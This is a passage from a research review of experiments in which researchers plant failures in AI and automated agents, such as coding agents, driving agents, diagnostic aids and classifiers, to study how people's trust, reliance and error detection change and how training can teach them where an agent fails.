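With the worse agents, predictability made little difference. Participants spent about as long aiming as when they played alone, so they had largely stopped using the agent's aim and had less chance to exploit the pattern in its errors. Workload was slightly lower with the predictable agent, but trust was the same. People apparently benefit from knowing how an agent errs only if it is good enough for them to keep using it.

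The comparison depends on the predictable and unpredictable agents being equally good. Daronnat and colleagues ran the agents alone to check this and found no statistically significant difference, but a small difference in skill could still exist and account for part of the gap. The time participants spent aiming measures how much they relied on the agent, but not whether they took over at the right moments.

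### Patterns in the output and patterns people expect

In some failure patterns, users can tell from the agent's output alone when it might be wrong, even if they don't know which situations cause it to fail. For example, a collision alarm can fail by staying silent when there is danger or by sounding when there is none. If it only misses dangers, a person can trust every alarm but has to watch carefully when it is silent. If it only gives false alarms, they can relax when it is silent but should check each alarm.

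Earlier research on automation found that misses and false alarms affect people's behaviour unequally. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, using a simulated task in which people steered drones away from collisions. One kind of error may be easier to notice, or the two kinds may affect trust differently. Users may therefore not learn the two patterns equally easily, even if an experimenter plants equal numbers of misses and false alarms.

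*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper on mental models in teams of people and AI, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

People may also expect an agent to fail on tasks that they find hard themselves, but language models sometimes fail on easy tasks and succeed on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes people less willing to use an AI tool. The study showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

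The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that failed on simple diagrams would seem harder to predict. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthis and colleagues suggest separating *alignment* from *clarity*, which their experiment had combined. Alignment is how well the agent's pattern of success and failure matches what a person already expects. Clarity is how certain the person is about what the agent can do. A pattern that matches expectations takes fewer examples to learn, but people can also become certain about a surprising pattern if it is obvious enough or they see enough examples. Both patterns in the experiment depended on how complex the diagram was, so they may have been about equally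 clear.

The average bid doesn't show whether participants learned the pattern. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid little for those and more for complex ones, while someone who learned the opposite should have done the reverse. If simple and complex tasks were equally common, the two people's average bids could be identical. A test of learning has to compare each person's bids on the two kinds of task. Anthis and colleagues propose that future experiments vary both how easily people can learn the pattern and how difficult the tasks with errors are.

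It is also an open question how many of a language model's failures follow patterns that users could learn. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), a study of training people to recognise a model's failures, starts with the question of whether any describable pattern covers a sizeable group of inputs with an unusually high error rate. If a model's errors are scattered over many small groups, a complete rule would have to list many combinations of conditions, and learning any one of them would prevent only a few mistakes.

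## How often, when and how visibly the agent fails

An experimenter who plants failures has to choose their rate, order, severity and visibility, because each can change how people behave. For example, two agents that each fail on four of 20 tasks can affect people very differently if one fails during the first five tasks and the other during the last five. A failure may cost a few cents or ruin the job, and it may happen with or without an error message that reveals it.

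### Rate and constancy

People follow an agent more when it is right more often. In *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents*, Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021) had 35 people, nearly all students, answer general-knowledge questions with help from an animated face. When a participant moved the cursor over one of a question's nine possible answers, the face responded with anything from a nod and a broad smile to a frown and a shake of the head. One version of the face gave its strongest nod to the correct answer on 80% of questions, and the other on 20%.

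In the first set of 50 questions, participants chose the answer that got the strongest nod an average of 41 times with the reliable agent and 14 times with the unreliable one. They answered 82% of the questions correctly with the reliable agent and 52% with the unreliable one. Someone who always followed the reliable agent would have scored 80%, so participants gained very little from being free to overrule it.

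The researchers chose success rates of 80% and 20% after a pilot with 11 students. The students relied completely on an agent that was right more than 80% of the time, even after seeing it make a few mistakes, and ignored one that was right less than 20% of the time. The chosen rates kept participants paying attention, but the study can't show how people treat a much more reliable agent, where over-reliance is likely to be strongest.

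They also controlled how often the agent was right on the first ten questions, which were easy enough for participants to judge its answers. The reliable agent was wrong on at most two of these, and the unreliable one was right on at least two. If the researchers had left this to chance, about three in ten participants would have seen the reliable agent make three or more early mistakes and might have formed a different opinion of it.

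A steady failure rate can also make people less watchful than a changing one. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

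After about 20 minutes, people whose system failed at a constant rate were substantially worse at noticing failures than people whose system's failure rate changed. A changing rate presumably gives people a reason to keep checking. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether the rate was constant or changing. A study that gives people nothing to do except watch the agent may therefore miss complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

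Users of language-model agents describe something similar. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked an agent's work at first but stopped once they knew it was doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. These are recollections, so they don't show how many errors people missed, but the situations are closer to the flight simulation, where attention was divided, than to the usual experiment with one task at a time.

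### Errors first or errors last

Researchers can isolate the effect of order by showing participants the same outputs in different orders. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) analysed data from 111 people who reviewed 40 photographs of insects and related animals, each labelled by a simulated classifier that got 19 right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

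Participants rated their trust after every five photographs. Among those who knew entomology, trust started high when the correct labels came first and fell as the errors appeared. When the errors came first, trust started low and rose only slightly, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Of the 27 people in the errors-first group, only eight wrote that their trust had increased, and five wrote that it had decreased. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

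Order made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both conditions, probably because they could not recognise many of its errors. Failures that people don't notice can't give them a bad first impression, so researchers who vary the order also have to check that participants can notice the failures.

These ratings measure trust, but order can also affect people's work. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), participants used a search tool to check whether staff in cooking videos followed a list of kitchen rules. The tool used a real model, so its failures were natural. The researchers wrote rules that exposed either the tool's strengths or its weaknesses and varied which kind participants saw first.

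People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated what the tool could do. The first group therefore understood the tool's strengths better, but knowing what an agent does well doesn't prevent errors if people stop checking it on tasks it does badly.

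A larger and more recent test found much weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box meant to surround a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. They believed an image classifier had placed the boxes, but the researchers had chosen the positions.

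In the first experiment, 60% of the model's 40 boxes were correct. Its accuracy either rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. The order had a small effect on how closely people's boxes matched the model's. It had small and inconsistent effects on how accurately people placed their boxes, and no effect on their trust or their estimates of the model's accuracy. In the second experiment, accuracy changed between two sessions, and participants believed the model had been updated in between. The order had no effect on how much they agreed with the model.

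The two sets of results may be compatible. The insect classifier went from always wrong to always right, or the reverse, while the face detector made some errors in both halves. Participants in the face study could also judge each box by eye and correct it immediately, so they had less need for a general impression of the model. The order of errors probably matters most when people must decide whether to check an output without knowing if it is wrong.

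Experience with one agent can also change how people rate another, without changing how they use it. Each participant in Moradinezhad and Solovey's study worked with two agents and rated both at the end on a trust scale from 10 to 70. A reliable second agent scored an average of about 56 from people whose first agent had been unreliable, and 36 from people whose first agent had been equally reliable. Yet both groups followed the second agent's suggestions about equally often. With only nine people in each group, a modest difference in reliance could have gone unnoticed.

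### How long confident errors affect people

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people recover from a short run of bad answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, then saw the result. The questions had made-up premises, so people could not use their own knowledge or look up the answers.

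The AI was ordinarily right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who knew these ranges could judge about 91% of answers correctly by accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 45% and rejecting the others. The control group judged 89% correctly, so its participants had learned to use the confidence figure almost as well as possible.

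For another group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row, on questions 11 to 15, with confidence between 70% and 100%. It then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
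|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | $1.18 |

After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors could again tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as people who had seen none. They still bet 1.5 cents less, so they had not regained their confidence in that ability.

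Participants in the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues bet on their own judgment, and could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but a low bet shows that someone is unsure how to read the confidence figure, not that they are unwilling to accept the AI's answers. Betting low was also reasonable, because nobody had told participants that the confident errors were over.

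The experiment shows that the damage lasts, but not whether early errors do more damage than late ones, because the confident errors always began at question 11. Testing the effect of timing would require another group that sees the same five errors near the end or spread across the game.

Correct answers given with low confidence did less harm than confident errors. A third group saw five correct answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. This group then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. Both kinds of mismatch made the confidence figure less useful, but people lowered their bets less when the AI had been right.

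Failures on one kind of task can also affect how people treat an agent on other kinds. In another version of the game, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind and by 0.5 cents on the other. So a researcher who plants failures in one part of an agent's work can't use the rest as an unaffected baseline.

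### How serious the error is

An error may be serious because the output is very wrong or because it could cause harm. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, varied both in a study of 232 people who watched simulated drives in an autonomous car. A display and a voice explained what the car was doing and why. Each participant saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, but the explanation was correct, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the action and the reason. In the last version, for example, the car might brake for a pedestrian while the display said that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

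| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Participants rated the driving itself lower when the explanation was wrong, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The lower ratings could be reasonable. If the display mentions a cyclist when there is a pedestrian, a passenger may suspect that the car has misidentified the pedestrian and might drive badly next time. Participants had also seen the same drive with different explanations, which may have drawn their attention to the errors.

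The researchers then looked at what would have happened if the car had done what the faulty explanation described. Some of these actions would have caused an accident, and others would have been harmless, such as a wrong turn. The potentially harmful errors lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points but had no significant effect on whether people said they would rely on the car. In this study, the presence of an error mattered much more than the harm it could have caused, since being wrong about both the action and the reason had lowered confidence by 2.3 points.

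These are ratings and stated preferences, since participants only watched and could not take control. Passengers who can take control may not act as they said they would. They may fail to take over in time, or grab the wheel after saying they would rely on the car.

The researchers also had to discard three of their original 27 situations because the car had driven badly, for example by exceeding the speed limit. If they had kept these situations, some low ratings would have been fair judgments of natural driving failures and harder to attribute to the explanations.

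People may also judge an error by how easily they could have avoided it themselves. In an older experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, described by Moradinezhad and Solovey, people looked for targets with an aid that was right 70% of the time. They trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more when its errors were on easy targets than when they were on difficult ones. Anthis and colleagues' 2026 study of an AI drawing tool found no significant difference of this kind. One possible reason is that their participants bid for future use of the tool, while Madhavan's decided whether to agree with the aid on each target.

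### Silent and visible failures in a coding agent

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had two rounds of three tasks. Each round had one task with correct code, one with a silent failure and one with a visible failure. The order varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed.

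Participants could not hand over a function until it passed the checks, so they had to act on visible failures. With a silent failure, they had to decide for themselves whether to look further. They resolved 10 of 36 silent failures in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In one task, the function was meant to total a gym member's charges, but it silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

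The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent failure:

| Step | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking in both rounds. In the second round, more of their checks were relevant to the task, and they nearly always recognised the defect when they had produced evidence of it. Seeing the results after the first round may have helped, because the results revealed failures that had been silent until then. But participants had also had more practice by the second round, and all of them had seen the results, so we can't separate the effect of seeing the results from the effect of practice.

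Participants' average confidence on silent failures hardly changed, from 4.17 out of 5 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. It was only slightly lower for the defects they missed than for those they resolved (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had caught a failure. The sixteen people who caught one silent failure and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

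Participants also paused more on the failures they resolved, spending 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% on those they missed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish resolved failures from missed ones. Skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent failures, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

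Success varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people (75%) resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 (8%) resolved a defect that made a function for merging overlapping gym classes also merge back-to-back ones. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks. Because the tasks differed so much, the overall rate of 39% reflects this particular set of defects more than how well programmers supervise agents. The difference between tasks had not shown up in the pilot.

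Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Overall, it seemed not to, since participants resolved 39% of silent failures before the visible one in the same round and 40% of those after it. But they resolved 12 of the 24 silent failures that came immediately after the visible one, and only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. (Together these make 13 of 35, or 37%, slightly less than the reported 40%.) The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success can undo this.

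That explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well. If the extra attention had faded, people should have gone back to resolving about 39% of silent failures, rather than 9%. Perhaps a success just after a failure is especially reassuring, or perhaps the low figure is mostly chance. It comes from six people, and three more resolved failures would have raised it to 36%. The difference between the two sequences was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). It remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task, but they still call the evidence suggestive.

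The comparison of silent failures before and after a visible one has another problem. Half of the "before" failures came in the second round, when participants had already dealt with a visible failure in the first. Only the silent failures early in the first round show how people behave before they have seen the agent fail visibly.

The visible failures were also more severe than the silent ones. They typically made a function return nothing or an empty list, while the silent defects affected particular cases, such as refunds. A participant who became more careful after a visible failure may have been reacting to how badly the code had failed, as well as to the warning. To separate visibility from severity, researchers could plant the same refund defect for everyone and give only half the participants a check that covers refunds.

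## Whether exposure to planted failures teaches better reliance

Suppose a driving agent copes well by day but fails at night. A trainee watches it fail on several night trips in a simulator and then supervises it on new trips. If the trainee takes over at night more often than an untrained person does, the training may have had any of three effects. The trainee may have learned that the agent fails in the dark. They may have become more suspicious of the agent in general, in which case they would also take over more often by day. Or they may watch more closely for the first few trips and then relax.

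Only the trainee who learned the rule knows where the error boundary is. Suspicion can still be useful, especially in someone who trusted the agent too much. People in the 2026 experiment by Anthis and colleagues used an AI drawing tool less after seeing it make more errors, which makes sense if they expected it to keep making them. But a suspicious trainee also loses the benefit of the agent when it drives well, and an alert trainee is protected only while the alertness lasts.

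To tell the three effects apart, researchers need to test trainees on new cases from both sides of the error boundary, some soon after the training and some much later. The cases have to be new because a trainee could remember the old ones. The table gives invented figures for a trainee who left the agent in control on 90% of all trips before the training.

| Effect of training | Day trips, soon after | Night trips, soon after | Day trips, later | Night trips, later |
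|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the rule | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| General suspicion | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Brief alertness | 90% | 40% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who tested only night trips soon after the training would see an improvement in every row. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes measuring the *reliance slope*, which is the share of right outputs a person accepts minus the share of wrong outputs they accept. Soon after training, it is 80 percentage points for the trainee who learned the rule, 50 for the alert one and 0 for the suspicious one. Later, the alert trainee's slope also falls to 0.

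The slope is a weaker measure when people can check the agent's work. Someone who distrusts the agent and checks everything will accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and so have a high slope, without knowing any rule. That checking takes time, so researchers also have to record how much people check when the agent is right.

### Operators who had seen an aid fail

Much of the evidence that exposure has a lasting effect comes from research using a simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise the spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each shown for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

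The researchers warned all the operators that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the operators. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These operators wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their lists so that none of them overlooked the two faults the aid had missed.

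The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis of the last. When it missed the tenth fault, 80% of the operators who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen missed alarms in training. On the thirteenth, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned operators had apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had learned from their training.

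The trained operators' vigilance lasted. In the quiet periods before the first nine faults, they requested information 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the warned group, and the researchers found no sign that the difference shrank as the aid kept working. But their extra vigilance did not extend to checking the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all operators accepted the false diagnosis at the end, with no difference between the groups.

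Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had run the opposite experiment, first reported in 2006, in which the planted failures in training were false diagnoses. They reported that operators who had experienced these failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than operators who had only been warned, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people became wary of the function that had failed, whereas Muir and Moray's pasteurisation studies had suggested that distrust spreads from one function to another.

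"The alarm can miss faults" is a coarse rule. An operator who learns it knows which part of the aid to watch but not which faults the alarm will miss, so the operator has to watch all the time. The researchers also treated more checking as better throughout, so they could not have distinguished an operator who knew when to check from one who checked constantly.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used the same kind of simulation to study how long the effect lasts. For half of their 88 students, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the start. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a false one at the end. Of the 44 people who had seen the early failure, 2 accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

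Among people who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, but their checking stayed high for the whole two hours. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for people who had not seen a failure. A researcher using only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

The number of errors gives weaker support for a lasting benefit. After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 people who had seen the early failure accepted a false diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not seen it. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 2 and 3. Most of the overall difference therefore came from people who had seen the aid fail within the past half hour. The groups are too small to show whether the benefit lasted or faded.

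People can also check the readings without taking them in. Of the 11 people who accepted the final false diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that could have exposed it, but four of those five could not correctly recall them. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to report. The spacecraft experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The warnings alone did little for operators facing their first missed alarm, while experiencing failures reduced errors but did not end them.

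### Showing people the situations that matter

Instead of waiting for an agent to fail in front of people, researchers can choose which parts of its behaviour to show them. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing the situations in which the agent's choice matters most. A *critical state* is one in which a few actions lead to a much better result than the rest. Many trained agents keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if they take action *a* in situation *s*. The situation counts as critical if

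highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose that a car can steer left, go straight or steer right. On an empty road, it values these at 9, 10 and 9, so the best is only 0.7 above the average. If a stopped car blocks the road and only the left lane is free, the values might be 10, −20 and −20, and the best is 20 above the average. With a threshold of 5, only the blocked road is critical.

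These are the agent's own estimates, so they can show what it has failed to learn. If an agent does not treat a red light as critical, a passenger should be ready to brake at red lights. An agent can also treat a harmless situation as critical, or recognise a critical situation and choose the wrong action.

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to each of these errors, using Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They built the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each. Seventy-two people took part in six groups. Five groups each saw one set, and the sixth was told only that the agent won 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six situations and said whether they would take control in each. Participants agreed that two of the six were truly critical.

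Seeing the agent take a wrong action had the clearest effect. People who saw one trusted the agent less than people who saw the correct set, and were more likely to take over in one of the critical situations. They were also more likely to take over in a weakly critical situation, which suggests they were somewhat suspicious of the agent in general.

The set with a missing critical state came close to testing whether people learn where the agent fails or just become suspicious of it. It omitted situations in which the paddle had to move up at once, but showed the agent responding correctly in the other kind of critical situation. Someone who drew the right lesson would take over when the paddle had to move up and leave the agent alone otherwise. People who saw a set with a missing or needless critical state tended to take over more often than those who saw the correct set, but the evidence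 was weak (p = 0.11). It also covered both critical situations, so it is equally consistent with suspicion and with the intended lesson.

Even among people who had seen the agent act correctly in both kinds of critical situation, almost half said they would take control, though with about 12 people in each group, that is only five or six participants. If the researchers had tested only situations in which the agent fails, these people would have looked like good supervisors. They may have wanted control whenever a mistake would have serious consequences, however well the agent had performed. They were also answering a question rather than playing, so an unnecessary takeover took no effort.

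In a second study, 60 people compared two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other stopped at 3,000. The weaker policy crashed only slightly more often, once every 640 time steps instead of every 700, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the stronger one handled. Participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, a minute of its driving, or its behaviour in random situations.

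Only people who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the weaker policy than from the stronger one. They were also less willing to take over in general than people who saw ordinary driving or random situations, so they had not simply become suspicious. This shows that they could tell which policy was worse. But the main analysis combined seven critical situations, including two in which the weaker policy was known to fail, so it doesn't show whether they knew in which situations that policy was worse.

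Choosing between two imperfect agents is harder when each is better at something. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes COGLE, a system in which users decide which of two AI-controlled drones should deliver supplies in the mountains. The researchers identified each drone's strengths through counterfactual experiments, in which they examined how the result would change if something about the mission or flight were different. Such experiments reveal differences between two drones regardless of the cause.

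After each choice, COGLE explained what the two drones did and why, and marked the risks on a map. These explanations had only a small effect on users' ability to pick the better drone by themselves. The risks varied with the terrain, the flight decisions and the goals of the mission, so an explanation of one flight may not have helped users much with the next. Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision. Users could then apply an explanation to the mission at hand, without having to learn anything that carried over to later missions.

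### Practice that did not improve judgment

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, ran a study of 234 people to test whether direct practice in finding an AI's mistakes would help people rely on it better. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. They judged ten reviews with advice from an AI that was right on eight of them, worked through eight more reviews, and then judged another ten with advice from an equally accurate AI.

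For 177 of the participants, the middle eight reviews were practice. The AI was right on only four of them, and it highlighted the words that had influenced its advice. These participants corrected the highlights, said whether the advice was right, and then saw the answer. The other 57, a control group, judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

The researchers expected practice to improve appropriate reliance, but participants' accuracy fell from 67% before practice to 63% afterwards. When participants initially disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before practice and 30% afterwards. When they disagreed and it was wrong, they kept their own answer 64% of the time before practice and 61% afterwards. The figures for wrong advice are rough, because the AI was wrong on only two of the ten reviews in each set.

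He and colleagues suspect that the practice gave people a bad impression of the AI. Acceptance of right advice fell most among participants who saw the AI's errors first, from 43% to 29%. However, the change between the two sets of reviews did not differ significantly among the groups, including the control group. The session took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy also barely changed. Across all groups, they thought on average that it had been right on 5.8 of ten reviews both before and after, although it had been right on eight.

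The lack of improvement in participants' judgment is easier to explain than the drop in their reliance. The researchers randomly chose which practice reviews came with wrong advice, so the errors had no common feature for participants to discover. Participants could mainly learn that the AI is sometimes wrong, and the practice made its errors seem more common than they were.

### Teaching where the failures are

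Over 100 rounds of trial and error, workers in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game learned a clean rule for when the AI failed. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach such a rule with nine examples. Their simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as football or music, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

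An algorithm chose the examples that should improve people's decisions most. For each one, the teaching had four steps:

1. The participant answered the question or let the AI answer it.
2. The participant saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and which choice would have been better.
3. The participant saw two contrasting examples, one just inside the group of similar questions and one just outside it, along with words typical of the group.
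4. The participant wrote down a rule, which stayed on screen during the test.

The test had 15 new questions, seven that the AI would get right and eight that it would get wrong. Taught participants could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so they had to rely on what they had learned. An untaught group could see the answer. The table gives average scores out of 100, based on how many words an answer shared with the correct one.

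| Group | Overall | Questions they answered | Questions they gave to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught, saw the AI's answer | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Taught | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught, wrote the right rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, wrote other rules | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Half of the 50 taught participants wrote the right rules, and they scored nine points higher than the other half, though they may also have been better readers. They didn't follow their rules consistently, since anyone who did would have given the AI only questions it could answer and scored close to 100 on them. If the AI's wrong answers earned nothing, the scores imply that people who wrote the right rules gave it about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong. That is a reliance slope of roughly 14 points, compared with 8 for people who wrote other rules. The untaught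 group's slope was 22 points, so seeing the AI's answer was evidently more useful than the lesson.

The contrasting examples may have helped people find the rule. Only 14 of 50 participants wrote the right rules after being taught with another method, which had no contrasting examples and also chose its examples differently.

Because so many people missed the pattern, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) explained it to them in the next version of the method, described in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They started from records of how people had decided with and without an AI. Their algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which one choice, using the AI or ignoring it, was nearly always best and people would gain by changing their usual habit. A language model then described each group, and the algorithm looked for cases that contradicted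 the description so that the model could correct it.

The AI models were real, so the failures were natural. Teaching people these rules raised accuracy at spotting traffic lights in noisy road images by 5.2% compared with no teaching. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, where showing people recommendations without teaching made their results worse. People who are told a rule don't have to discover it, but they still have to recognise which cases it covers and be willing to follow it. Image quality may be easier to judge than whether a question belongs to a particular group, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

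Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, taught people about a whole policy instead of individual cases. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small grid, and corrected its moves. The system then replaced the agent's policy with the pre-trained alternative that best matched the corrections. The researchers had trained these policies with different rewards, so an update could make the agent worse, and participants knew this. Participants in three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

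One group saw the two policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent. Another saw a random board, and a third saw the board on which the policies' scores differed most. The researchers then checked which policy was better across 18 boards. When an update was harmful, the third group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first group. The third group also did slightly better when the update was helpful. This suggests better judgment rather than general suspicion, which would have led them to reject helpful updates too.

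At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the agent play. In the largest-contrast group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who did not. The other groups showed no such difference. Yet people who saw the familiar board were at least as satisfied with the demonstrations, and felt more strongly that these showed how their corrections had changed the agent.

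The method works only if the board with the largest contrast is representative. If a new policy scored 6 points lower on one board and 1 point higher on each of the other 17, it would be better overall, but the demonstration would show the one board where it did worse. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing demonstrations may not suit other settings. Their participants also chose a policy right after watching it, so the experiment did not test whether they could later predict where it would fail.

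### What separates the better results from the worse

The studies differ most obviously in whether the failures fell into a category people could recognise. Spacecraft operators could tell an alarm from a diagnosis, and participants in the grid experiment only had to compare two policies. The hotel reviews with wrong advice had no recognisable feature in common. Seeing scattered failures can make people check more, as a visible failure may have done briefly in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, but it gives them no reason to check one output rather than another.

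People also seem to need to see successes on cases similar to the failures. A trainee who sees an agent fail on three night trips can't tell whether the problem is darkness, rain or driving in general. A successful trip on the same road in daylight rules out most of the alternatives. The paired examples in the question-answering study and the paired policies in the grid experiment provided this kind of comparison. The number of successes matters too, because people may rely too little on an agent that fails on half the training cases but only a fifth of the later ones.

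People who find the rule don't always apply it. The question-answering participants had their own correct rules in front of them and still gave the AI nearly half the questions it would get wrong. Training may therefore need to include practice in applying the rule, with feedback both when accepting the agent's output is right and when it is wrong.

Lee combines several of these ideas in a proposal for preparing people to work with AI. Users would practise on selected failures and on pairs of cases in which a small change reverses the AI's answer. They would then get cards that list when to trust the AI, when to double-check it and when not to use it. The organisation would add new failures to the training as they emerged. The proposal also calls for testing whether the skill lasts and carries over to other tasks and new versions of the model. Lee has not yet tested the programme in an experiment.

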